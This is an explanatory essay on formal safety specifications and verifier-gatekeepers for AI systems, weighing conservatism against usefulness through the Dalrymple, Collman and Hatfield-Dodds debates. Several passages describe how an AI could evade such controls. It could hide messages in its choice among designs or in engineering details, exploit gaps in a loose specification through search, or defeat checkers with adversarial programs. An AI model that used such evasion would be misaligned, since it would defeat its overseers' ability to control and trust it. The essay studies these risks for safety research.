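# Conservatism and usefulness in formal safety specifications for open-ended AI tasks

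## What a formal safety specification permits and forbids

A formal safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects of an AI system are acceptable. An automatic checker compares each action the system proposes with the specification and blocks any action that it cannot show to comply. Suppose an AI agent running simulations for a chemistry laboratory proposes to delete two terabytes of intermediate files from a finished run to make room for the next one. Nobody will need the files again. A strict rule, "delete only files that a person has marked as disposable", blocks the deletion, and the next run waits until someone has looked through the disk. A loose rule, "delete no operating-system files", allows the deletion, but it would also allow the agent to delete the only copy of last year's measurements.

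Engineers have long written specifications for systems that do one narrow job, such as flight controllers. For these systems, they can often find a rule that blocks little useful work and allows little harm. Researchers disagree about whether such a rule exists for general-purpose assistants or for agents that plan and carry out scientific research.

### World model, specification, verifier and gatekeeper

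*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of proposals that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. In the laboratory, it would cover which programs and people read which files. The safety specification defines which of those effects are acceptable, for example "no deletion removes data that someone will later need". The verifier proves that an output, or the whole system, meets the specification according to the world model. Where a full proof is infeasible, it bounds the probability of failure.

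A policy π is the rule the AI system uses to pick its next action from what it has observed and done so far. A world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because its builders cannot always assign a probability to everything. For example, they may know that a colleague still reads some of the old files, but not how likely that is for any one file. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair (π, m), such as the probability that no needed file disappears. The verifier computes that number or a range that contains it. The system counts as guaranteed safe when the result falls in a region the designers have declared permissible, say above 0.9999.

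The world model is there because harm happens outside the computer. Without one, a specification can only relate the system's inputs to its outputs. Dalrymple (2024) points out in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of a programme at the British research agency ARIA, that this is enough for some properties, such as robustness to slightly altered inputs, but not for any kind of physical safety.

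The same thesis describes a gatekeeper, the component that lets an AI's output reach the world only if it passes the verifier. A powerful AI model searches for an action together with a proof that the action meets the specification, and the gatekeeper checks the proof, which is far easier than the search. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a few hundred lines of human-written code can do the checking, so people don't need to understand the AI model or the proof. The gatekeeper blocks every action without a proof, including harmless actions that the verifier failed to prove.

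Stopping an action can also be dangerous, as when someone switches off the controller of a moving car. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore add a simple, trusted backup controller that takes over and brings the system to a safe state.

ARIA has since scaled back its ambitions for the gatekeeper. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann judges that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely. The programme moved £18 million from training AI models to developing tools for writing and checking specifications and proofs, and cybersecurity is now its first area of application.

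Dalrymple and colleagues require that an AI system can satisfy its safety specification completely, "in order to relieve optimisation pressure". A reward function, the more familiar way to tell a system what its designers want, scores outcomes, and if the score has no upper limit, the system can always gain by raising it further. They therefore allow bounded reward functions as a special case of specifications and exclude unbounded ones. Specifications can also express conditions that reward functions typically cannot, such as conditions on what would have happened if the system had acted differently, or comparisons between several runs of the same system.

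A safety specification does not require an agent to do anything useful. A laboratory agent that never acts, for example, satisfies a rule against deleting needed data. Designers have to state the task separately.

### Why aircraft are easier than chatbots

For an aircraft controller, the specification can be a few inequalities. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety filter flown on a modified F-16 in September 2024. The designers set an altitude floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet, a permitted load on the pilot of 0.2 to 4 g, and a geofence (a line on the map that the aircraft may not cross). Each limit becomes a function h that is zero at the limit and positive on the safe side. For the floor, h is the altitude minus 18,700. The designers combine the limits by requiring that the smallest of these functions never drop below zero.

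The world model in those flights described the aircraft with eight numbers, including its position, its angles and its roll rate. The filter used these to calculate whether a prepared escape manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, would still keep the aircraft inside the limits. As the margin shrank, the filter gave less weight to the pilot's commands and more to the escape manoeuvre. The filter completed all 14 test points, including some in which pilots deliberately tried to break the limits.

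Both kinds of error occurred even here. Near the altitude floor, the filter intervened "relatively far from the boundary", which Singletary and colleagues count as conservatism. Although the commands always stayed within the load limit, the measured load exceeded it by fractions of a g because the real actuators behave in a more complicated way than the simple delay that represented them in the world model.

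Aircraft engineers call an unneeded intervention a nuisance and explicitly design against it. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) sets out requirements for a system that pulls an aircraft up before it hits the ground. The system must be free of nuisances and must "do no harm". The second requirement means that the recovery manoeuvre must not injure the pilot, damage the aircraft or lead to uncontrollable flight, and that the pilot must be able to intervene.

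All of this is routine because the specification refers only to quantities that instruments measure, and the equations that connect a command to its effect are well known. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice has neither advantage. Advice to skip breakfast is harmless to most readers but dangerous to some people with diabetes, so a robust specification would need a very detailed world model of readers and their circumstances. To avoid this, Dalrymple and colleagues consider forbidding only advice that the chatbot itself believes to be harmful. Verifying that would require a reliable method of reading beliefs out of a neural network, which is difficult for opaque models.

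The word "harmful" is also vague, and people disagree about whether borderline cases involve any harm. Designers can instead use a measurable proxy that usually accompanies harm, such as the presence of certain words. But a proxy that works in ordinary use can fail once a capable system searches for outputs that meet the specification, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Any definition of harm also needs a baseline, such as the "default utility" in Dalrymple and colleagues' definition or the outcome of doing nothing, which Ammann mentions.

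Most AI systems that people want to specify fall between the F-16 and the chatbot. A specification for the laboratory agent, for example, can define file names and sizes exactly, but not "data that someone will later need." Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from none to a complete encoding of everything humans want. They expect specification to get harder as systems move into more open-ended settings.

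### Wrongful blocks and missed harms

Three sets of actions are enough to describe how a specification can go wrong: the actions it permits (P), the harmless actions (H), and the useful actions, meaning those that advance the task (U). A wrongful block is a harmless action that the specification forbids (in H but not P), and a missed harm is a harmful action that it permits (in P but not H).

A specification is conservative when P contains only part of H and nothing outside it. Meeting such a specification is sufficient for safety but not necessary. A specification is loose when P contains at least one harmful action, and exact when P and H are the same set. A loose specification can also produce wrongful blocks. For example, "Delete no operating-system files" permits deleting the measurements but forbids deleting a useless file left over from last month's system update.

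The set U is needed because the number of blocked actions does not measure how much work remains possible. A specification that permits only doing nothing prevents all harm, but it also prevents all work. This outcome is called paralysis. The term also covers specifications that permit some actions, even many, but no useful ones, such as one that lets an agent list files but never write them.

For some kinds of action, no checkable specification can permit every safe action and forbid every unsafe one. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI agent and must admit only those that never perform a certain forbidden operation. A program might try to solve a puzzle and perform the forbidden operation only if it finds a solution. This program is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution, and no procedure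 can confirm that for every puzzle that has none. A gatekeeper that admits nothing unsafe must therefore reject infinitely many safe programs. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, similarly show that no general guardrail for AI agents can block every dangerous program without also blocking some safe ones.

This matters less because few people need an exact specification. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper can do its job if there is a checkable list that contains everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse. It may then admit or refuse the remaining safe programs. The Linux kernel already works this way. Its verifier admits small extension programs from users only if it can prove them safe, so it rejects some safe ones. In terms of the three sets, an acceptable compromise would be a set P that lies inside H and covers all, or enough,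 of the harmless actions in U. The dispute about open-ended tasks is over whether anyone can write down and check such a P.

A safety specification can err by forbidding harmless actions or permitting harmful ones. In a hypothetical example, an AI agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 9,900 are harmless and 100 are harmful. A strict rule permits 2,970 of the harmless actions and none of the harmful ones. A loose rule permits 9,801 harmless actions and 20 harmful ones.

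| Rule (invented figures) | Harmless actions passed | Wrongful blocks | Wrongful-block rate | Missed harms | Missed-harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2,970 of 9,900 | 6,930 | 70% | 0 of 100 | 0% |
| Loose | 9,801 of 9,900 | 99 | 1% | 20 of 100 | 20% |

The strict rule causes 6,831 more wrongful blocks than the loose one and prevents 20 more harms, so it is better if one missed harm is worse than about 342 wrongful blocks. That may be true of a leaked password but not of a badly formatted table.

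The rates also compound over a long task. Suppose a task needs ten harmless actions in a row, blocks fall on them at random, and the agent has no other route. The loose rule then lets about 90% of such tasks finish, while the strict rule lets about six in a million finish. In practice blocks do not fall at random, which can help or hurt. If the work requires 3,000 of the 9,900 harmless actions, the 2,970 that the strict rule permits could include nearly all of those 3,000 or none of them.

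Designers can respond to these figures in two ways that are easy to confuse. The first is to change the strictness of their existing rule. For example, a rule that estimates the chance that someone will need a file could permit deletion when that chance is below 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000. This lets through more harmless actions, but also more harmful ones. Each level of strictness gives a wrongful-block rate and a missed-harm rate, and these pairs form the method's trade-off curve. Designers can also reach points between the strict and the loose rule by tossing a coin for each action to decide which rule to apply, which gives 35.5% wrongful blocks and 10% missed harms on average.

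The alternative is to shift the curve with a better specification or a better world model. Suppose the designers of the invented rule add a record of which files people have opened in the past year, and the new rule allows 8,910 harmless actions and still no harmful ones. The wrongful-block rate falls from 70% to 10%, and the missed-harm rate stays at zero. The old rule might not have achieved both rates at any threshold.

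The same choice arose in the F-16 tests. To stop the small overshoots in load, Singletary and colleagues could enforce a tighter limit on the commands, which would move the system along its existing trade-off curve between safety and usefulness by denying the pilot some safe manoeuvres. Or they could shift the curve by modelling the actuators more accurately, which would address the cause of the overshoots.

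Both rates apply to a particular stream of proposed actions and can change when the stream does. Pérez-Acle ran 2.2 million random programs through a simple test that checks only the first steps of each. Among unsafe programs of the longest length tried, an eight-step test wrongly permitted 30.2%, while a 32-step test wrongly permitted only 0.2%. Pérez-Acle then wrote programs against particular checkers, each designed to obtain the checker's verdict and do the opposite. Every checker that ran for less than the full running time of the program written against it got that program wrong. A low missed-harm rate on ordinary proposals is therefore weak evidence that a checker will catch harmful proposals from an AI system that looks for gaps.

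### Where conservatism comes from

A harmless action can fail a safety specification because of the specification's wording or because of flaws in the world model. If the action would still fail with a perfect world model, the wording is the problem.

If an action would still fail the specification even if the designers knew more about the laboratory, the wording is responsible. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a proposal with this problem, which requires that an AI have no incentive to influence any part of the external world. Deleting old simulation files and sending a reply that somebody asked for both influence the world, so the rule excludes them however much the designers know.

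Pérez-Acle measured how often a crudely worded specification rejects safe programs, using very small model programs with three to five internal states. The intended specification was that the program never performs a forbidden operation. The crude version required that the forbidden operation appear nowhere in the program, even in a part that never runs. It rejected every unsafe program, but it passed only 71.9% of the safe programs with three states and 47.3% of those with five. Programs this small could be checked exactly, so all the wrongful rejections came from the wording.

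The world model is responsible when the specification draws the line in the right place and the verifier still cannot show on which side an action falls. The laboratory's rule might be exactly right: "no deletion removes data that someone will later need". If the world model contains nothing about who reads which files, it has to leave open that someone will need any of them, and no proof goes through. Rewriting the rule would not help. (A verifier that runs out of time before it finds an existing proof blocks harmless actions too, but there more computing power is a remedy.)

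World models are deliberately incomplete. Ammann gives the example of a model containing only the claim that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. The model is sound, meaning that everything in it is true, but it is incomplete because much that is true about the temperature, including its actual value, does not follow from it. A guarantee requires the model to be sound but not complete. If the specification requires a temperature below 60 degrees, the verifier can prove from this model that the requirement is met, without anyone predicting the temperature.

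Suppose the specification now requires a temperature below 40 degrees, and the real temperature never rises above 30. The system is safe, but the verifier cannot prove it because the model allows 45. The proof also fails if the specification stays at 60 and the modellers, being less certain, raise the model's bound from 50 to 80, even though the model is still sound and the system has not changed.

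A sound overapproximation is a model that includes every behaviour the real system can show, and usually some that it cannot. If every behaviour in the model meets the specification, then so does every real behaviour, and this is the entire basis of the guarantee. But the proof can fail even when every real behaviour meets the specification, because a single modelled behaviour that violates it is enough to defeat the proof, even if that behaviour could never occur. Widening the model protects against unexpected behaviour but also adds impossible accidents that the verifier has to rule out.

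How much a wide overapproximation reduces usefulness depends on what it covers. *Containment Verification* (2026) uses the widest one possible for the AI system itself, modeling it as able to output any action. This assumes nothing about the AI's intentions or abilities. The paper's proofs concern the software between the AI and the outside world, and must show that this software enforces the safety rules whatever the AI outputs. Such a wide overapproximation is workable because the software can still stop a bad output.

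A person who has read a chatbot's answer acts without such a filter. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate, and they suggest that the world model instead contain a set of possible behaviours for each person. The verifier must then prove that the specification holds for every behaviour in the set. For example, a chatbot might advise a reader to take one tablet with food. If the set contains only behaviours that follow the instructions, the proof may succeed, but it does not apply to a reader who does something else. If the set also includes misreading the label and taking ten tablets, the model includes a poisoning, and the verifier cannot prove that the advice is safe. A set wide enough to be sound for all readers would include a harmful misreading of almost any medical advice, even good advice.

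## The argument that open-ended tasks leave no middle ground

When Dalrymple and colleagues announced *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* online in 2024, readers questioned whether any specification for open-ended work could be both safe and useful. One critic, Joe Collman, debated this with davidad, in *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*. (Dalrymple posts under that name.) Collman doubted that people could have both a system that helps in ways they had not considered and a system that cannot produce harmful output. "Allowing the former seems to allow the latter," Collman wrote. The full argument runs as follows:

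1. A general-purpose system is valuable partly because it helps in ways that nobody listed beforehand.
2. A specification that permits only listed behaviour excludes that help.
3. A specification that permits unlisted behaviour also admits unlisted harm.
4. So no specification keeps the help and guarantees safety.

Suppose the laboratory agent notices that a thermometer has been drifting for a month and emails the chemist who relies on it, though nobody had listed emails about thermometers as a permitted action. A rule that lets the agent email anyone about anything important would allow this email, but it would also allow a mistaken one that persuades the chemist to throw away good data.

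Even if all the premises hold, they show only that no specification can permit all of the unlisted help and none of the harm. A compromise could still be acceptable if it permitted enough of that help. To rule this out, the sceptics have to show that the help it permits would be too little to be worth having.

### How much help a list leaves out

A specification can permit actions nobody has thought of by describing their properties instead of listing them. "Run any analysis that only reads data and writes to its own folder" covers an unlimited number of analyses, and one of them might reveal the drifting thermometer. The rule still excludes help whose effects nobody has assessed, such as the email. How much useful work a strict specification rules out therefore depends on how much of that work has effects people can describe in advance.

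Dalrymple thinks a good deal of useful work can be specified narrowly. His example is robots that install solar panels without hurting animals or irreversibly changing existing structures, and that talk to people only from a tightly structured script. He also argues that the economy could grow enormously without anyone having direct access to a general-purpose system, if people agreed on specifications for many separate narrow uses.

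In July 2026, after leaving ARIA's programme, Dalrymple described a very strict approach in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*. In his example, a powerful AI system is locked in a secure container and asked to design a face mask of a given cost, weight and efficiency. Many designs might qualify, and the AI could hide a message in its choice among them. The specification therefore includes a ranked list of perhaps 50 tiebreakers, such as surface smoothness, so that only one design is best. The AI must prove that its answer is that design, so its only remaining choice is whether to answer.

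Dalrymple guessed, without giving a derivation, that tasks suited to this treatment generate 5 to 12% of GDP, and he called the approach "quite restrictive". Requiring a single answer also goes beyond ordinary safety. A specification that accepted any harmless mask would cover more work, but it would give the AI some room to hide things.

Developers who accept such limits may also lose to developers who do not. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports using AI to write formally verified software but expects machine learning to remain better at many tasks. People will want those tasks done too, and someone will have to deal with the risks. Hatfield-Dodds adds that a narrow tool can easily become an agent. A user can ask the tool which action would be best, have it express the answer as commands for a robot, and run this in a loop. A specification that covers only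 the tool's answers would not cover the robot's actions.

### Whether harms have something in common

The premise that unlisted behaviour brings unlisted harm is false for some kinds of harm. Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, mentioned a proof that one Amazon cloud customer cannot break out of their container and affect another customer's. Customers can run programs Amazon has never seen, for purposes it never listed. The guarantee still holds because every harm of this kind requires crossing from one container into another, which useful programs don't need to do.

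To extend this to open-ended tasks, designers would need a description that covers every serious harm, including harms nobody has imagined yet, but few helpful actions. The world model would have to express this description, and the verifier would have to check it. Dalrymple accepts much of this. He writes that there must be natural concepts, definable within a formal world model, that reliably pick out "at least the worst stuff", and that people must find them. The deontic sufficiency hypothesis is his claim that a workable set of such concepts exists. He wants to exclude only the worst outcomes, so a specification could meet his standard and still allow many smaller harms.

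Wei Dai, another participant in these discussions, questioned whether such a description could separate side effects from propaganda. Dalrymple had earlier proposed that an AI pursue its goals without interfering in human decisions. But almost everything a useful system does changes what some people later decide. New solar panels, for example, affect where people build houses and which jobs they take. A specification that counts all of these changes as interference forbids the panels, while one that exempts side effects in general lets an AI use them to influence people. Dai did not see how any definition of interference would allow the panels and still exclude propaganda.

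Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, also argues mathematically that no description of harm can be complete. Young treats the truth about what is harmful as a random variable O, whose entropy H(O) measures how uncertain that truth is before anyone consults the specification S. The mutual information I(O; S) measures how much of this uncertainty the specification removes. Young argues that for an ambiguous concept such as harm, I(O; S) is always smaller than H(O), so some uncertainty remains however much data the designers collect.

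This rules out an exact specification but not a conservative one. In the invented example of 10,000 actions, S can be a rule's verdict on each action. The strict rule, which lets no harm through, removes only about 6% of the uncertainty about which actions are harmful, because nearly everything it blocks is harmless. The loose rule removes about 52%, although it misses 20 harms. Young proposes the ratio of I(O; S) to H(O) as a measure of how well an AI system is aligned, but here the ratio is higher for the rule that lets harm through.

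Young also suggests building physical limits on speed, force and reach into a machine's hardware, as a way to permit unforeseen behaviour without first defining harm. A robot arm with a weak motor can do many things its designers never considered, but it cannot crush anyone. Such limits do little to prevent harm that spreads through words.

### Changing someone's mind

The 2024 debate began when a commenter asked what kind of specification would let a conversation radically change a person's ideas but not drive the person insane. One of Dalrymple's favoured goals for an AI system is to defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings. A rule about boundaries can forbid injuring someone's body, but in a conversation the person has invited the influence, and good and bad influences both come through what is said.

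Other simple rules fail too. A cap on how far a person's beliefs may move would block someone from changing religion after months of careful thought. A ban on false statements would miss manipulation by omission, which Collman raises as a possibility. Designers could ask the person afterwards whether they approve of the change, but a deluded person may approve wholeheartedly. If designers ask beforehand, many people will refuse changes they would later have been glad of.

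A medical criterion such as "no reader develops a psychotic disorder" looks more promising, because psychiatrists can diagnose such disorders and the criterion leaves people free to change their ideas. But the verifier has the same difficulty here as with the advice about tablets. If the world model allows that any reader might be close to a breakdown, the verifier will reject almost every intense conversation.

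Dalrymple's response is to avoid such conversations. He suggests that very capable systems should influence minds only by achieving agreed goals in the world, which would exclude general-purpose chatbots until someone solves a much harder alignment problem. Collman objected that a malicious system could still manipulate people indirectly. Dalrymple had himself described how a system could encode harmful messages in irrelevant details of an engineering design, but he expected that training the system to prefer simple designs would make this rare enough.

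Collman replied that leaving out information can manipulate people too, and that a penalty on complexity would probably also remove helpful behaviour. For example, an unrequested safety catch makes a design more complex, just as a hidden message does. The unique-answer method that Dalrymple described in 2026 removes the hidden message more reliably than a penalty does, but it also removes the safety catch unless someone thought to ask for it.

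### Doing nothing and locking the world in place

A specification strict enough to exclude all these influences may cause paralysis, in the form of inaction or lock-in. Dalrymple considers inaction the most likely way for his approach to fail. Inaction is at least easy to notice, and people can then revise the specification, but they may instead give up and use an unchecked system.

With lock-in, the system acts, but it keeps the world on whatever course the specification rates as least harmful. A laboratory agent told to make data loss as unlikely as possible might withdraw everyone's permission to write to the disk, which would keep the data safe but stop research. As noted in the comment that opened the debate, the least harmful course need not be a good one, because a safety specification ranks outcomes by harm and not by how desirable they are.

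Dalrymple replies that a system only needs to keep risk below a limit, such as one catastrophe per millennium. Lock-in narrows the range of possible futures far more than that requires, and designers can penalise the excess. He proposes taking the futures that the world model predicts and keeping only those in which the task succeeds. The system should then make the real distribution of outcomes, q, as close as possible to this filtered distribution, p. A standard measure of the difference between them is the sum, over all outcomes x, of q(x) log₂[q(x)/p(x)].

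Suppose the task is to free disk space. In the futures where this succeeds, the laboratory next takes up one of eight projects, each equally likely. An agent that frees the space and leaves the choice of project alone produces the same distribution, so its penalty is zero. An agent that frees the space by committing the laboratory to one project receives a penalty of log₂ 8, or 3 bits.

Collman called this penalty a "two-edged sword" because the specification leaves out many outcomes that people want to be likely. Making an outcome certain when it previously had probability r incurs a penalty of log₂(1/r) bits, whether the outcome is good or bad. If there was a 1% chance that someone would rescue a forgotten set of measurements, an agent that ensured the rescue would be penalized 6.6 bits, more than twice the penalty for taking away the laboratory's choice of project. So a penalty on lock-in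 can also discourage the unlisted help that makes a general-purpose system valuable.

Collman also doubted that a risk limit would prevent lock-in, because most ways of keeping the risk of catastrophe within the limit might still be highly undesirable. A limit permits more plans, but it does not ensure that the chosen plan is good.

As a fail-safe, Dalrymple would give the system goals that end on a certain date, so that it gains nothing by controlling what happens later. Collman asked whether this also gives up any guarantee about what happens after that date. It doesn't have to, because designers can end the goal after a week and still check the specification over ten years. The world model would then have to cover ten years of possible events, and more proofs would fail. Ammann, answering a similar objection, favours short deployments, after which the system shuts down or enters a safe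 mode unless the verifier clears it to continue. This works well for harms that show up quickly, but if the agent deletes the only copy of last year's measurements, nobody may notice until long after the deployment has ended.

### Search and the gaps in a loose specification

Designers who want to avoid paralysis can loosen the specification and accept a few missed harms. How much harm results depends on how the AI system chooses its actions. The loose rule in the invented example permits 9,821 actions, of which 20 are harmful, so an agent that picks among them at random does harm about once in 500 choices.

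Now suppose the agent draws n permitted actions at random and carries out whichever frees the most disk space, and that the harmful deletions free the most because they remove whole archives. The chance that the agent does harm is then 1 − (1 − 20/9,821)ⁿ, which is 18% with 100 candidates and 87% with 1,000. The risk rises even though the rule is the same as before and the agent is not selecting for harm.

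This is how Goodhart's law affects a loose specification. The effect depends on a correlation between the score and the harms that the specification misses. If the harmful deletions freed no more space than the harmless ones, the chance of harm would stay at 0.2% no matter how many candidates the agent considered.

Even when an agent can satisfy its specification completely, as Dalrymple and colleagues require, the task can still give it an incentive to exploit gaps in the specification. Telling the agent to stop once it has freed enough space would reduce that incentive. Dalrymple also wants automated attackers to look for gaps before anyone relies on a specification, but a more capable planner might find some they miss.

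Search can also make a strict specification more useful, which weakens the sceptics' case. If a rule permits no harmful actions, a better planner can find more of the useful actions it permits without finding any harmful ones. For example, a weak agent that is banned from deleting unmarked files may give up, while a stronger one moves them to cheaper storage. This advantage depends on a sound world model, since a planner can exploit errors in the model as well as gaps in the rule.

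### Whether a sound model can still be useful

Andrew Dickson, another critic, argues that proofs about the physical world will apply only to rough approximations of it, and at best for short periods. His example is the landing of the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers formally checked the onboard computer system for design errors, but they proved nothing about the landing itself.

Misinformation is one example of how this limits useful systems. As Dickson points out, a chatbot's answer may end up in a political speech or an email to anyone in the world, so the modellers do not know whose minds to include in their model. Even a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context. If the model included all these later uses, it would be hard to prove any answer safe.

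Ammann replies that a sound model does not need complete measurements and can often ignore small-scale detail. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and the robot beat most human players. But Ammann acknowledges that the simplification has no certified limit on its error, so the robot's success does not show that a simple model can be both useful and sound. Ammann would add a monitor that compares incoming data with the model and hands control to a backup controller when the two do not match. That helps with a robot, whose errors show up in its sensor data, but not with misinformation that spreads after a conversation has ended.

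In the 2024 talk, Hatfield-Dodds raised the more general doubt that a world model only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the model matches reality closely enough. In a comment on Ammann's reply to critics, listed in *All of Zac Hatfield-Dodds's Comments + Replies*, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that non-vacuous sound overapproximations are feasible. An overapproximation is vacuous when it is so wide that nothing useful follows from it. Hatfield-Dodds also complained that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of advanced AI in general to argue that it is important.

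Ammann's essay partly answers this argument. Ammann proposes using the approach where the science is solid, as in electrical grids, supply chains and some research and development, and argues that many narrow applications could together cover a wide range of tasks. Ammann also expects AI assistants to make formal models much easier to write. The two sides disagree about how far the approach extends into biology, particularly to the screening of DNA synthesis.

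Hatfield-Dodds also argued that monitoring would be pointless if people had a real guarantee. But the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and the monitor looks for signs that it is wrong. The doubt about useful models is harder to answer by argument, and Hatfield-Dodds asked for a demonstration. The F-16 flights come close to one, but only within narrow limits. Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution in July 2026 that ARIA's world-modelling work for larger systems, such as supply chains and power grids, was still theory, and that he expected the first useful tools at the end of 2027.

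## The claim that a sufficient and workable specification exists

Dalrymple's deontic sufficiency hypothesis is that people can find a specification strict enough to prevent catastrophe but loose enough to meet. ("Deontic" refers to duties and prohibitions.) He stated it under the name davidad in a December 2022 post, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. He called the post an early draft, and in 2024 he added that his ARIA thesis had largely superseded it. Any plan to check powerful AI systems against a written specification still relies on some claim of this kind.

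### What the hypothesis asserts

A trajectory is one possible course of events in the world model over a finite period. A feature gives each trajectory a number that is never above zero. Zero means no violation, and lower numbers mean worse violations. According to the hypothesis, there is a set of features with these properties:

- People can understand the features.
- If all the features are near zero, people can be reasonably confident that humanity is very likely to survive.
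- Technology within reach of present science can, with high probability, hold all the features at zero.

In Dalrymple's analogy, someone who knows nothing about music can still protect a listener's ears by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. If L is the loudest level in a concert, the feature is the smaller of 0 and 80 − L. A concert that peaks at 75 decibels scores 0, and one that peaks at 95 scores −15. Anyone can understand this feature, keeping it at 0 protects the ears, and a limiter on the amplifier can keep it there. The rule blocks a few loud seconds that would hurt nobody, but it leaves plenty of music to play and doesn't require a definition of good music. The hypothesis is that a similar feature exists for AI safety.

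The second and third properties, sufficiency and feasibility, are in tension. Let S be the set of trajectories on which all the features are near zero. If every trajectory in S is safe, so is every trajectory in any subset of S, so designers can make a specification sufficient by adding or tightening features. But a system that can reliably keep the world inside S can also keep it inside any set that contains S, so designers can make a specification feasible by dropping or loosening features. Each property is trivial to satisfy alone, since an empty S contains nothing unsafe but no system can meet it, while an S that contains every trajectory is easy to meet but prevents nothing. The hypothesis is substantial because it requires a single S to have both properties.

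Dalrymple wrote this claim as a chain of implications. He sought a property Q such that any world satisfying every principle humanity would endorse on reflection also satisfies Q, and AI does not kill everyone in any world satisfying Q. He described a "vast moral gulf" between satisfying all those principles and AI merely not killing everyone, and found it plausible that something natural lies within it. A wide gulf makes such a property more likely to exist, but people must also be able to write it down and check it.

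A specification can be feasible in this sense without being useful. In a footnote, Dalrymple says that for an initial period the features should count only the effects of the system's own actions, since otherwise a violation by anyone on Earth would count against it. Under that scoring, a system that does nothing scores zero, so an assistant or a laboratory agent, which is responsible only for its own actions, could meet the specification by staying idle. To establish that a middle ground exists for such systems, advocates must show that some policy keeps the features near zero and also completes enough of the work. Ammann describes this combination as a reach-avoid problem, in which the system must reach a goal while staying out of forbidden states.

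Dalrymple expected that if the hypothesis were false, people would find out before deployment, making the result "a flop rather than a catastrophe". That is right for feasibility, because if no useful plan passes the verifier, no plan is deployed. The same reasoning does not apply to sufficiency, because if the designers overlook a kind of harm, the proofs still succeed, and people may discover the gap only when the harm occurs. Protection against this depends on people's judgement that the features cover enough, which the verifier cannot check.

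### Why the hypothesis leaves out most human values

In *A list of core AI safety problems* (August 2023), Dalrymple proposed specifying the absence of a catastrophe plus "a handful of bounded constructive tasks", such as supplying clean water. He did not try to specify human values as a whole because they are hard to write down and people's judgements of outcomes are inconsistent, even within one person. He cited the law as a precedent, since societies have reduced harm by drawing increasingly formal lines around what is definitely bad without first agreeing on what is good.

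The constructive tasks are meant to cover harms that prohibitions miss. For example, an AI system could starve a town without touching anyone in it. Dalrymple therefore wanted Q to include a minimum of good things, such as enough resources for everyone to keep at least their previous standard of living. He saw this as a way to gain time. He wrote that in the long run humanity will need AI that learns much more of what people value, or forgo enormous benefits.

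Dalrymple acknowledged that the absence of a catastrophe is also hard to specify. He thought most of the difficulty lay in connecting human concepts with the physical mechanisms through which an AI system can act. Wei Dai raised a further difficulty with the example of AI-generated propaganda that leaves everyone effectively insane. To recognise this catastrophe, a verifier would have to judge whether an argument leads people towards something wrong by their own real values. Dai thought this required a specification of human values, which the approach is meant to avoid.

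Dalrymple answered that the powerful system would argue only that its plan meets the specification. People would settle the moral questions beforehand, with help from AI no smarter than they are. He also wanted the world model to stay largely agnostic about human behaviour, and he warned that someone could misuse the method by adding a detailed model of how human nervous systems respond to language. The system might then produce a plan that works by persuasion. This is a problem for verifying conversations, because a model detailed enough to show which words harm people would also help a planner find those words.

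### Boundaries

Dalrymple's optimism in 2022 came largely from work by Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant on the boundaries of living systems, such as a cell's membrane, a person's skin and senses, or a country's borders. A rule against crossing such boundaries without consent might protect people even if the specification doesn't describe what they want.

*«Boundaries», Part 3a* (Critch, 2022) divides the world at each moment into four parts: the interior of a living system (V), its actions (A), its perceptions (P) and the environment (E). The actions and perceptions together make up the boundary. When the boundary is intact, outside influence reaches the interior only through perception. Critch measures departures from this as infiltration, which for one time step is I(V′, A′; E | V, A, P). This is the information the environment gives about the system's interior and actions at the next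 step (V′ and A′) beyond what its present interior, actions and perceptions already give.

Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin and, if it lands heads, injects a sleeping person with a sedative. The person's blood reveals the result a moment later, but nothing they perceive does, so infiltration is 1 bit. If the person is awake and reads the result on a screen, infiltration is zero because the information enters through perception, and it is also zero if the screen shows a lie that makes them lose their savings.

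Some boundary crossings are welcome. Critch's example is two single-celled organisms that exchange DNA. One opens its boundary in a way that lets the other's decision process keep working, and the other decides to open too. Critch counts this as a crossing but not a violation. For people, the equivalent is a clause that permits crossings they consent to. Dalrymple also wants such a clause, so that an overzealous protector does not stop a surgeon from operating, but he has said that he does not see how to work out the mathematics.

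Dalrymple tests for a violation by comparing two models of a person. In the simple model, outside influences arrive only through the usual channels, while the richer model allows any outside influence. An action pierces the boundary if it makes the simple model's predictions worse relative to the richer model's. In the comments on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, he applied this test to several cases. Distracting someone by speaking is probably not a violation, but a noise that damages them is. Enclosing someone's house in concrete probably is one, because the simple model predicts that people can walk to nearby streets. If the person is already a prisoner, more concrete adds no new prediction error and so no new violation. Destroying someone's food supply almost certainly does not pierce the boundary, and withholding a cure definitely does not.

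A critic in the same discussion expected every definition of a boundary to be either insufficient or infeasible. Either it would be easy to describe a way to torture or destroy a person without piercing the boundary, or the boundary would be so wide that people could not avoid piercing it. If it enclosed a person's whole state, ordinary life would cross it constantly, and everything would depend on implied consent. Another participant objected that the critic had asserted this about all definitions without proving it.

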